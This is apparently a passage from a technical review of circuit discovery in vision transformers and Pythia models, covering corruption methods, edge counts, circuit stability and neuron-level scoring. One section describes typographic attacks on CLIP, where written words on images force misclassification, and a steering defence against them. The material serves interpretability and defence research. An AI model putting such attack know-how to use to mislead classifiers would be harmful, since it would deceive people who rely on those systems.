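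The 80% target also allows systematic failures. A circuit could meet it while misclassifying 25 of the 128 photographs, perhaps every one that shows a zebra from behind. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that average faithfulness can hide failures on individual inputs, so it's worth looking at the photographs a circuit gets wrong.

The paper's appendix describes keeping edges whose logit difference is below the threshold and pruning those above it. With positive thresholds, this rule would keep every edge that has no effect. Because the published circuits are sparse, the rule is presumably stated backwards, and anyone reimplementing the search would need to check its direction.

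### Why images need inpainting

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared swapping a word in a text with adding random noise to the word's vector. When they patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while word swaps gave almost no peak. In GPT-2 small, noise made a head that helps with the IOI task look harmful. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never reaches in normal use, and they recommend swaps.

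Photographs have no single word to swap, so the easiest substitute is to add noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to all the visual tokens (the vectors made from the image) to reduce accuracy to chance. But this destroys the background along with the object, so edges that carry background information also look important.

Blacking out the zebra would leave the background unchanged, but networks can treat a black patch as evidence for some class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends dropping the patches from a vision transformer's input instead, as does *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025). Dropping patches works well for testing what the network does without them, but it's awkward for activation patching because the corrupted run then has no values at those positions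 to swap in.

The choice of corruption can change the findings. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) found that the middle MLP layers of BLIP appeared important when it used matched pairs of images, but later ones did when it used noise. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared noise with plain black and plain white images and found that the choice mattered less. The share of correct answers that patching recovered differed by about one percentage point on questions about relations and locations. On recognition, the task closest to Vi-CD's, it was 82% with noise and 92% with either plain image.

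Żukowska and colleagues took their inpainted images from ForAug, a dataset that Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, built to train classifiers on new combinations of objects and backgrounds. An automatic segmentation model proposes up to three outlines of the object, and an inpainting model fills the hole for each. Six trained classifiers then help to choose among the results. For an object cut-out $f$ and a filled background $b$, the score is

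$$\log \bar{P}(f) + \log\left(1 - \bar{P}(b)\right) + 2\log\left(1 - \left|\tfrac{\text{size}(f)}{\text{size}(b)} - 0.1\right|\right)$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average probability that the classifiers give to the correct class. The first term favours cut-outs that still look like a zebra, and the last discourages very large ones. The middle term penalises backgrounds that still suggest a zebra. It is −0.69 if the classifiers give the background a 50% chance of being a zebra, but only −0.05 if they give it 5%.

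The score is used to pick the best outline for each image, but the background doesn't have to pass any fixed test, so some backgrounds may still lead the network to answer "zebra". Before starting a search, one should run the full network on the corrupted images and discard any pair whose corrupted image still gets that answer.

Inpainting also changes more properties at once than a word swap. Changing "keys" to "key" alters one property of the sentence, whereas removing a zebra takes away its stripes, its legs and the presence of an animal. The circuit will include edges that carry any of this information, even if they do the same job for every other animal. *V-SEAM* (2025) uses narrower corruptions that edit objects, attributes or relations in the image. Replacing the zebra with a horse would also be narrower, and would direct the search towards what distinguishes the two animals.

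### Counting the edges

Vi-CD's graph has 2,041 edges because all the heads in a layer share one input node. Each of the 12 layers has 13 senders (12 heads and an MLP block), and the embedded image is also a sender. The counts below are calculated from this layout, with layers numbered from 0.

| Receiver | Edges in layer $\ell$ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attention input | $1 + 13\ell$ | 870 |
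| MLP block | $13 + 13\ell$ | 1,014 |
| Final output | – | 157 |
| All receivers | – | 2,041 |

If every head had its own input, the 870 edges into attention would become 10,440 and the total would be 11,611.

Sharing one input among all the attention heads in a layer makes the circuit less specific. An edge from a head in layer 2 to the attention input of layer 9 shows that at least one head in layer 9 uses the contribution, but not which one. If one head in layer 9 uses it to recognise zebras and another uses it to recognise cars, patching the edge changes both uses. Patching nodes has the same problem, which edges were meant to solve. The problem affects 43% of the graph.

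### Results against EAP and EAP-IG

Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than EAP-IG's at similar accuracy. On ViT-B they reached nearly full accuracy with under 10% of the edges, or about 200 connections by the count above. EAP did little better than pruning at random. The methods ranked in the same order on OpenCLIP. Żukowska and colleagues ran every method on the same graph and used the target logit for the gradient methods as well.

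This supports the idea that a sequential search finds better small circuits, but it doesn't show why. Increasing the number of EAP-IG steps from 3 to 10 made little difference, so a rough average along the path is probably not the main problem. The cause may instead be that EAP-IG scores edges independently, or that removing a whole object is too large a change for gradients to predict well.

An experiment could separate these explanations by patching each of the 2,041 edges exactly, with all the other edges clean, and keeping the edges with the largest effects. This takes about as much compute as Vi-CD. If the resulting circuits are as poor as EAP-IG's, the problem is scoring edges independently; if they match Vi-CD's, it is the gradients.

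The paper doesn't make clear how many classes the comparison covers. The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, which would mean 1,000 per model. The appendix describes circuits for the classes of Imagenette, a subset of ten chosen for being easy to classify. It lists thresholds for 20 classes: those ten plus zebras, tabby cats and eight dog breeds. Other experiments use circuits for three kinds of gun. Without thresholds for the rest, it seems safest to treat the results as evidence about roughly 20 classes.

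A lead in faithfulness may not hold on new inputs either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four methods, including EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, on fourteen tasks with 30 random seeds each, and compared the circuits' faithfulness with their behaviour on held-out inputs. Faithfulness often ranked the worse circuit higher. In one set of EAP-IG circuits, the error rate was 24% when removed edges carried values from other inputs and 46% when they carried average values. A tenfold difference in size is unlikely to result from such a ranking error, but the study is a good reason to test class circuits on photographs not used in the search or to choose the threshold.

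### Which classes share edges

Żukowska and colleagues also compared circuits for different classes by Jaccard similarity. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shared more edges with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench (a fish). The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles. Circuits from repeated searches for the same class overlapped more than circuits for different classes.

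So the circuits reflect the class to some extent, since a search that returned the same general-purpose edges every time wouldn't produce this pattern. However, Jaccard similarity only measures how much two circuits' sets of edges overlap. An edge counts as shared even if the same head sends one vector along it for a corgi and a different one for a revolver.

### Would a circuit that always answers "zebra" pass?

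Step 4 tests a zebra circuit only on photographs of zebras. A circuit that answers "zebra" for every animal would score 100%.

If the circuit has no edges, the network receives only the inpainted picture and should predict something other than "zebra". Any information that leads a circuit to predict "zebra" must therefore come from the clean photograph, but it could be as general as the presence of an animal.

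The search may even make this more likely, because it uses only the zebra logit. Suppose that seeing an animal adds 4 to the zebra logit and 3 to the horse logit, that stripes add 3 to zebra, and that a plain coat adds 3 to horse. The full network classifies both animals correctly. A zebra scores 7 for zebra and 3 for horse, and a horse scores 4 for zebra and 6 for horse. A search for the zebra circuit prunes the plain-coat edge, because that edge carries nothing useful in photographs of zebras. The remaining circuit still scores 7 against 3 on zebras, so it is perfectly accurate by Vi-CD's measure. But it classifies every horse as a zebra, because a horse now scores 4 for zebra and only 3 for horse.

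*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) found a similar problem in methods that prune an image network while preserving its output for one image. These methods selected neurons that had been inactive on that image and became active only after the pruning, so the selected pathway had little to do with how the network had processed the image. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that a circuit can match the full model on the tested input and compute a very different function on other inputs. Using 128 photographs, as Vi-CD does, is better than using one, but they are all of the same class.

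To settle the matter, one could run the zebra circuit on images of horses, dogs and churches, each with its own inpainted copy, and count how often it wrongly predicts "zebra". *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses a similar rule when it restores pruned weights in a vision transformer to repair one class. A repair counts only if the share of other classes' images that the model assigns to the repaired class rises by at most one percentage point and overall accuracy falls by at most one point.

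A complementary test removes the circuit and measures the damage. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) does this for language tasks with a score that can be written as

$$\text{net} = \min(1, K_{\text{target}}) - \bar{K}_{\text{others}}$$

where $K$ is the effect of removing the circuit, scaled so that 1 equals the effect of patching every candidate component, and $\bar{K}_{\text{others}}$ is its average over the other tasks. If removing the zebra circuit has an effect of 0.9 on zebras and 0.8 on other classes, the net score is only 0.1, and the circuit is mostly general machinery for recognising objects. For image classes it would help to report the damage class by class, because a corgi circuit ought to affect other corgis more than churches.

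### What the combined circuits add

Żukowska and colleagues searched for 20 circuits for each Imagenette class in OpenCLIP and kept those with over 80% accuracy. For every pair of classes, they merged circuits from the two classes and tested the result on images of both, without further search or training. The merged circuits could tell the two classes apart.

A circuit that gave the same answer to every image would get at most half of a balanced set of two classes right, so a merged circuit that does clearly better must respond to some difference between the classes. OpenCLIP's possible outputs also included all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so ruling out the other class in the pair wasn't enough to produce the correct answer.

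But the experiment tests only the merged circuit, not the two circuits it combines. In the example above, the horse circuit would contain the edge for a plain coat that the zebra circuit lacks, so merging them would fix the zebra circuit's error and hide it. The Imagenette classes are also very different from one another, so distinguishing a tench from a church may need only rough information about the image. Distinguishing toy, miniature and standard poodles would be a harder test, and the paper lists thresholds for all three.

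In the same experiment, Żukowska and colleagues also searched directly for circuits that separate two classes, using an equal mix of images from each. Most of the edges in these circuits had appeared in circuits for both classes. The researchers interpret this as reuse of the class circuits, but one would expect the same overlap if class circuits consist largely of edges that help to recognise any object.

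### What the background hides

The search ignores edges that carry only background information, but classifiers also use backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced a set of tests to measure how much ImageNet models depend on them, and Nauen and colleagues found that pasting objects onto backgrounds from other classes lowers accuracy.

The unchanged background also helps the circuit pass the test in step 4. Suppose a network answers "zebra" when the zebra logit is above 5, and the object contributes 6 and the savannah 3. A circuit that keeps only 4 of the object's 6 still reaches 7, because the edges outside the circuit add the savannah's 3. With an office in the background, it would reach only 4 and fail, but testing it on ordinary zebra photographs would not reveal this.

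One could measure this help by filling the edges outside the circuit with values from another class's background. The kept edges would still carry values from the original photograph, so a fall in accuracy could also come from the mismatch between the two scenes. Pasting the zebra onto the new background first and using that picture for both runs would be cleaner. ForAug already supplies objects and backgrounds separately.

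One could also reverse the corruption by keeping the zebra and replacing the savannah. A search on those pairs would find the edges that carry background information, and comparing them with the zebra circuit would show how much the network relies on the zebra and how much on the background.

### Removing the effect of written words

CLIP models are vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. For example, a model may classify a photograph of a dog as an orange if "orange" is written on it. Żukowska and colleagues searched OpenCLIP for the edges responsible for these errors, using 13 words that made effective attacks. They treated the picture with the word as the clean input and the picture without it as the corrupted one, because the text is the information of interest.

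They then tried to switch the behaviour off by steering, which means changing activations while the network runs. For each sender in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its output with and without the text. This gives a direction $v_p$ for each position $p$ in the image. Steering removes part of the output $h_p$ that points in that direction:

$$h_p^{\text{steered}} = h_p - \alpha\,\max(0, c_p)\,v_p$$

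Here $c_p$ measures how much of $v_p$ the output contains, and $\alpha$ is the strength. If $c_p$ is 4, a strength of 0.5 reduces it to 2. If $c_p$ is negative, nothing changes.

The table gives the averages Żukowska and colleagues report before and after steering. "Attack success" is the share of pictures that the model classifies as the written word.

| | Large text | Many small texts | Text along the border |
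|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy, pictures with text | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy, pictures without text | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The fall in attack success is partly by design, because the results are for the steering strength that cuts it by 90%. The bottom row is more informative because it shows the loss that comes with that cut, which is about one percentage point for large text and seven for border text. Steering the same number of randomly chosen edges reduced attack success much less, so the circuit identifies places where the text has an unusual influence.

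But the starting figures in the border column look wrong. Elsewhere in the appendix, Żukowska and colleagues list the attack success rate without any defence for each word and style. For "church" the rate is 48.5% with large text, 74.9% with small texts and 75.4% with border text, but in the steering results "church" starts between 46% and 49% in all three columns. The listed rates for twelve of the attack words average 39% for large text, 61% for small texts and 67% for border text, so all three columns in the table start from roughly the large-text value. One explanation is that all three tests used pictures with large text. The border column would then show how well a circuit found on border text defends against large text, and the defence against border text itself would be untested.

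### Did steering test edges or nodes?

The class circuits passed a test at the level of edges, since step 4 keeps only the selected edges clean. The steering experiment is weaker evidence about edges because, as the appendix describes it, it tests a set of nodes. It changes the senders' outputs, which reach every downstream receiver, including those whose edges aren't in the circuit.

The random controls don't resolve this, because they match the circuit's number of edges but not its number of senders. A random tenth of the 2,041 edges should by chance involve about 105 of the 157 senders, and the discovered circuit may involve far fewer. A better control would keep the circuit's senders and steer only what they send to receivers outside the circuit. If attack success fell just as much, selecting specific edges would have no benefit beyond selecting the nodes.

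Defences that use only nodes can be effective. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) defended OpenCLIP models against typographic attacks by switching off attention heads that attend to text. They ranked heads by how much of their attention fell on written words, then added them one at a time to the set to be switched off, as long as accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than one percentage point. The set contained at most 10.1% of the heads, and accuracy on a typographic version of 100 ImageNet classes rose by up to 22 percentage points. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that ranking by attention gets noisier in deeper models, but it also works with heads. Nobody has yet shown that a defence based on edges reduces accuracy less than one based on heads when both are tested on the same model and attacks.

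The two approaches seem to disagree about which layers matter for the text, but their findings may be compatible. Żukowska and colleagues suppressed attacks by steering only edges into early layers. Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the written word from the network's activations, and these did poorly until the second half of the layers. But the classifiers used only the class token, an extra vector that collects information for the final answer, while Vi-CD's steering changes every position in the image. The text may therefore be present in the image patches in early layers and reach the class token only later. Training the same classifiers on the patches would show whether the text is present there early.

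## Checking that a circuit survives repetition

Żukowska and colleagues found an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 between repeated searches for one class, which means that two circuits of equal size share 75% to 89% of their edges. A single search therefore returns some edges that a second search would not, and a single list doesn't show which ones. Repeating the search helps to separate the edges that belong to a mechanism from those that depend on the choice of sample, threshold or metric.

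### The procedure

The network, the task, the type of corruption and the source of the inputs stay the same throughout.

1. Draw at least three fresh samples of inputs and run the search on each.
2. Calculate the Jaccard similarity of every pair of circuits and compare it with chance. Two random circuits that each keep a fraction $p$ of the edges have an expected similarity of about $p/(2-p)$, or 0.18 if they keep 30%.
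3. Test each circuit on the other samples' inputs, without searching again.
4. Keep the edges that appear in most of the circuits.
5. Run the network with only those edges clean, on inputs that no search used. For comparison, do the same with equally many edges drawn at random from one of the circuits.

Steps 2 and 3 can seem to conflict. Circuits that share few edges but work on each other's inputs probably contain interchangeable or unnecessary edges. If circuits share most of their edges but fail on each other's inputs, the few edges that differ are important.

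These steps don't test the choice of threshold or metric, so it is also worth repeating the search at a slightly higher and a slightly lower threshold and scoring the circuits with a second metric.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this kind of check on a simple copying task. The input is five unrelated words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again. The model should then output the target word. The corrupted input replaces the repeated five words with random ones, so there is no longer a pattern to continue.

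The rule is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands, from rare to common, by how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 words, with matching lengths. A control condition mixed all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. For each pairing of the five models with the five conditions, they drew three fresh samples and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

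They chose one threshold per model using only the control condition, so differences between bands can't come from tuning the threshold. Their formula is the version of ACDC's rule that caps the total loss, but the software seems to cap the loss added by each deletion instead, because every threshold was below 0.002 and the finished circuits' KL divergence from the full model was between 0.21 and 0.71.

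In the table, "chance" is calculated from the share of edges kept, and accuracy is the average over circuits tested at edge level.

| Pythia model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Overlap by chance | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 92% | 90% |
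| 410M | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlap by about 0.37, while circuits from two searches within the same band overlap by only 0.39. The difference between bands is statistically reliable in all five models, but small. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band would not have the within-band comparison, and might conclude from the low overlap that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

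The circuits also work on each other's inputs. Across the five models, a circuit's average accuracy on another sample's inputs was 99–102% of its accuracy on its own. In the largest model, though, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three searches of the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this combination of different structure and equivalent function "phantom specialization".

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words, a gap that isn't visible in the averages. The researchers attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being slightly larger and tending to contain the edges of the others. This is a reason to include difficult inputs in the sample when extracting a circuit.

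In a further test that didn't use the circuits, the researchers took the residual stream at the last position of one run and inserted it into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted stream at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two runs used the same band. However, these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was always in the last fifth of the network. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the test shows little about how the model computed it.

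### The edges that recur

Bayat Makou and colleagues then counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The edges common to all five, which they call the universal core, reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Including edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters.

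Keeping only the edges found in every search is therefore too strict. If some searches keep one of two interchangeable edges and some keep the other, as in the min(sum, 1) example, this rule drops both. Keeping the edges found in most searches usually retains at least one.

The universal core also fits earlier research, which found that language models copy using two kinds of attention head. One kind records which word came before each position. Induction heads, in later layers, use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, the core includes all 25 heads that attend as induction heads are expected to. The core's 14% result in that model shows that having the right heads is not enough when many of their connections are missing.

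To test whether the remaining edges are specialised, the researchers added each band's own edges to the universal core. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

It isn't clear which edges they added. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit: 12, 30, 45, 51 and 76 points. This would happen automatically if they had added every edge of the band's circuit that wasn't in the core. That explanation would also fit the paper's statement elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test would then show again that whole circuits transfer, but it wouldn't isolate the effect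 of edges unique to a band.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the edges' own band. The researchers attribute it to the corrupted values they used, because it vanished when they set the removed activations to zero. But zeroing also reduced the gains in the three largest models to less than half a point, which left almost nothing to compare. When they used average activations instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points but wasn't statistically significant. There may therefore still be a little real specialisation.

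### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

All of these accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, in which only the selected edges carry clean values. Most studies use a more lenient test that keeps every outgoing edge of the circuit's nodes. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation.

The difference can be large. In Vi-CD's graph of ViT-B, a head in the first layer has 24 outgoing edges: 11 to later attention inputs, 12 to MLP blocks and one to the output. If a circuit selects only one of these edges, a source-level test also includes the other 23.

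In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core scored 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, which is the 85-point inflation mentioned earlier. The source-level score is higher than the 88% that the full circuits reached at edge level. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points.

Source-level evaluation also can't compare two lists of edges from the same nodes, because it gives them identical scores. It is a reasonable test of claims about which nodes matter, but Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend treating its score as an upper bound for claims about edges.

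### Would the tests notice two different mechanisms?

If every circuit transfers to every condition, the tests may be too weak to detect a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. One rule is to find an earlier occurrence of a token in the prompt and copy what followed it. The other is to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

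Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers first tested whether the rules used different components. In six of the seven, switching off the attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not recall, and switching off the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. They then ran the same circuit search on those six.

| | Same rule, different samples | Different rules |
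|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy on the other circuit's inputs | almost unchanged | 58% |

The scoring compares only the two rules' answers, so 58% is close to chance. The 0.21 overlap is also close to the 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. The tests can therefore detect a difference in mechanism this large.

But this is an easy case because one rule depends mainly on attention and the other on MLP blocks, whereas two mechanisms in a trained language model could share most of their components and differ in only a few connections. The researchers acknowledge that their control doesn't show whether the procedure would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally.

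### A second task, and the limits of the result

A further test used another 75 circuits, extracted for subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number separates the subject from the verb. The main result held, with edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovering 99.6% to 103.8% of circuit accuracy on average. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 points.

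Two other patterns didn't carry over to the agreement task. Rare words no longer gave larger circuits, and in four of the five models circuits now transferred better from common words to rare ones. Those patterns seem specific to the copying task. The researchers didn't repeat the source-level comparison or the residual stream swaps on the agreement task.

The evidence covers one family of models, two simple tasks and one way of varying the inputs. On the copying task, the transfer test could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Each edge was also included or excluded at all text positions at once, so two bands could appear to share an edge that they used at different positions. The overlap figures are imprecise because there were only three samples per condition, and the researchers recommend at least five for models with a billion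 parameters or more.

Word frequency was also a good choice for showing that different circuits can do the same job, because the task gives the model little reason to treat rare words differently from common ones. The differences between circuits for corgis and revolvers may be less superficial, and checking this would require a transfer test between the two classes.

### Changing the method or the metric

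A circuit can survive repeated sampling and still depend on the method that found it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on the copying task, and the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits reached at most 15% accuracy when matched in size to ACDC's, which reached 88–96%. This agrees with Vi-CD's finding that a sequential search gives better small circuits. However, the EAP-IG circuits consisted of the highest-scoring edges, which may not connect, and selecting edges that do connect might narrow the gap.

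Seth and colleagues found a sharper disagreement on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. A method called CD-T, which tracks how each component's contribution passes forward through the network, produced a circuit that scored well on two faithfulness measures. But its fifteen highest-ranked components included none of the heads researchers had identified by hand, and twelve were MLP blocks.

Miller and colleagues (2024) gave the earlier warning that changing how one removes the edges outside a circuit can reverse the ranking of methods. Seth and colleagues summarise those findings, and the scores from their own comparison include such a reversal.

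| Method | Faithfulness with corrupted values outside the circuit | Faithfulness with zeros outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 |

EAP-GP is better by the first measure but much worse by the second. A repetition study should therefore state its removal method and, if possible, include another method.

### Two readings of instability

Żukowska and colleagues interpret their overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 as a sign of real redundancy in the model. They think that several partly overlapping circuits can recognise a zebra and that each search finds one of them. They suggest that circuit discovery should produce a distribution of plausible circuits instead of a single circuit.

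There is independent evidence that models contain backup routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues' 2023 description of the "Hydra effect", in which removing important attention heads leads other heads to contribute more. They also cite work that found several parallel routes in Llama-2 7B writing the same answer to the residual stream.

A more sceptical reading is that the method doesn't identify a mechanism, so the differences between its circuits show little about the model. One reason for this doubt is sampling error. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), found that gradient-based scores vary greatly from input to input. EAP-IG averages such scores over a sample, so a different sample can change which edges pass the cut-off. Seth and colleagues found more stability when they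 used EAP-IG to select whole nodes, with overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 across three random seeds. But a method can consistently select the right nodes and still vary in which edges it keeps.

Sampling error also explains part of Vi-CD's variation. Żukowska and colleagues searched 20 times per class with samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 photographs, and the overlap rose with every increase in sample size. Redundancy in the network doesn't depend on how many photographs the researcher uses, so some of the variation between small samples must come from the search.

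The other reason for doubt, which larger samples would not remove, is that even an exhaustive search with perfect scores may not single out one mechanism. In a separate 2025 study, summarised by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions that were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found multiple circuits with zero error, several interpretations of the same circuit and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

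The two readings are compatible, because if a network has interchangeable routes, several circuits are correct and a search has no basis for choosing between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results directly support the claims that searches are unstable and that multiple valid circuits exist, but are only consistent with the model itself having independent routes.

One of their results is evidence against the model having a complete backup route for the copying task. Removing a circuit from the full network reduced accuracy on the task to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the other six. If the model had a second route that shared no necessary edges with the first, it should have continued to work. Any redundancy is more likely to consist of interchangeable paths that depend on a shared set of necessary edges.

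The unstable edges are mostly connections to or from attention heads. In Vi-CD, edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both vision models. In the Pythia models, 75–93% of band-specific edges involved attention. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by EAP-IG score, 59–84% of the band-specific ones scored too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. These edges may matter little, or they may be redundant, since EAP-IG divides credit among interchangeable edges and so lowers the score of each.

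### When different inputs use different mechanisms

Circuits may also differ because the inputs differ. Franco and colleagues (2026), whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues describe, traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families that matched the prompt's template, including the order in which the names appear. A search that mixes templates could return different edges depending on how many prompts from each template the sample contains. Circuits for zebra photographs might form similar families, such as one for close-ups and another for distant herds.

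Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one family works on another, so the families could be another case of different edges performing the same function. However, Franco and colleagues found that the same head can carry different signals under different templates. A list of edges wouldn't show this, because it records only that the head is connected.

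### Observations that would separate the explanations

To compare two circuits, A and B, from different samples, researchers can run three tests on the full network. The first removes only the edges unique to A, the second removes only those unique to B, and the third removes both sets. If removing either set alone lowers accuracy by 2 points and removing both lowers it by 4, the edges make small separate contributions. If removing both instead lowers it by 40, the sets can stand in for each other, and the network needs at least one of them.

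| Observation | Search error | Interchangeable edges | Different mechanisms for different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger samples | Overlap approaches 1 | Overlap levels off below 1 | Overlap is higher among samples with the same mix of inputs |
| Remove the edges that differ | Little damage, even together | Much more damage together than separately | Each set damages its own type of input |
| Test each circuit on the other's inputs | It works | It works | It fails on the other type |

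Even if removing both sets of edges causes no damage, there may still be redundancy, because the network may have a third route. A stricter test would run the search 20 times and remove every edge that appears in some of the circuits but not in most.

Neither Żukowska and colleagues nor Bayat Makou and colleagues report this experiment. ViT-B would be convenient for it because its graph is small and Żukowska and colleagues have already run the repeated searches for some classes. However, an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training photographs, so 20 samples of 128 must reuse some of them. Two random samples would share about a dozen photographs, which slightly raises the overlap between their circuits. Splitting the class into separate groups before sampling would avoid this.

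## Which neurons carry the signal along an edge

In ViT-B, an edge carries a vector of 768 numbers for every patch. Finding out which part of that vector matters requires breaking the sender's output into smaller pieces and scoring each one.

### Splitting an edge from an MLP block

An MLP block contains a hidden layer of neurons, 3,072 of them in ViT-B. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, define a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. The first determines how strongly the neuron activates on a given input. The second is the vector that the neuron adds to the block's output, multiplied by its activation. If $s_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ its output vector, block $u$ contributes

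$$z_u = \sum_j s_j\, w_j + b$$

The constant $b$ is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so it drops out of the difference between them. Putting that difference into EAP's formula gives

$$s(u \to v) = \sum_j (s'_j - s_j)\,(w_j^\top \nabla_v L)$$

Each neuron's term is the change in its activation multiplied by the alignment of its output vector with the gradient at the receiver.

| Neuron | Change in activation | Alignment with the gradient | Contribution to the score |
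|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The edge scores 0.3, but neuron 1 alone contributes 0.6. Neuron 3 contributes −0.4, pushing the output away from the right answer and cancelling most of neuron 1's contribution. If neuron 3 contributed −0.7 instead, the edge would score 0, and a method that ranks whole edges would drop it along with neuron 1, its most useful neuron.

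The same split works for EAP-IG and RelP, because they only replace the gradient with another vector that all the neurons share. ACDC and Vi-CD produce no score to split, but one can compute gradients afterwards in the pruned network, with the removed edges held at their corrupted values. For images, the score is also a sum over patches, so one can see where in the image each neuron mattered.

The neurons' scores add up exactly to the edge's estimated score, but that estimate can differ from the true effect of patching. Where the metric is flat, as in the min(sum, 1) example, the gradient is zero and every neuron scores 0, even if the network depends heavily on them together.

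### What the receiver adds

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ combines everything that the receiver does with its input. If the receiver is another MLP block, the gradient splits by neuron too. Let $c_k$ be the input vector of receiving neuron $k$, and $g_k$ the gradient of the loss with respect to that neuron's total input. Leaving layer normalisation aside,

$$w_j^\top \nabla_v L = \sum_k (w_j^\top c_k)\, g_k$$

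Neuron 1's alignment of 0.3 might be the sum of 0.5 through one receiving neuron and −0.2 through another. The product $w_j^\top c_k$ depends only on trained weights, like the edges that Olah and colleagues read directly from InceptionV1, while the activations and $g_k$ vary with the image. An edge between two MLP blocks in ViT-B contains about 9.4 million pairs of neurons, so in practice one keeps only the largest terms.

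If the receiver is an attention layer, the gradient is a sum over the query, key and value of each head. Separating the terms shows which head uses the signal, and whether the signal changes where that head attends or what it copies. This would recover some of the detail that Vi-CD loses because all the heads in a layer share one input.

### Attention heads need a different split

In the layout given earlier, 1,872 of the 2,041 edges in Vi-CD's graph start at attention heads, 144 at MLP blocks and 25 at the embedded image. Only the 144 edges that start at MLP blocks, 7% of the total, can be split by neuron.

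A head also has internal coordinates, 64 in ViT-B, but they are arbitrary. Rotating the coordinates of its values and undoing the rotation in its output matrix doesn't change the function the head computes. The same rotation would change what an MLP block computes, because the block applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately.

One alternative is to split the output by source position. At position $i$, a head outputs $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector it copies from there. Between the clean and corrupted runs, the contribution from position $j$ changes by

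$$A'_{ij} v'_j - A_{ij} v_j = (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\, v_j + A'_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

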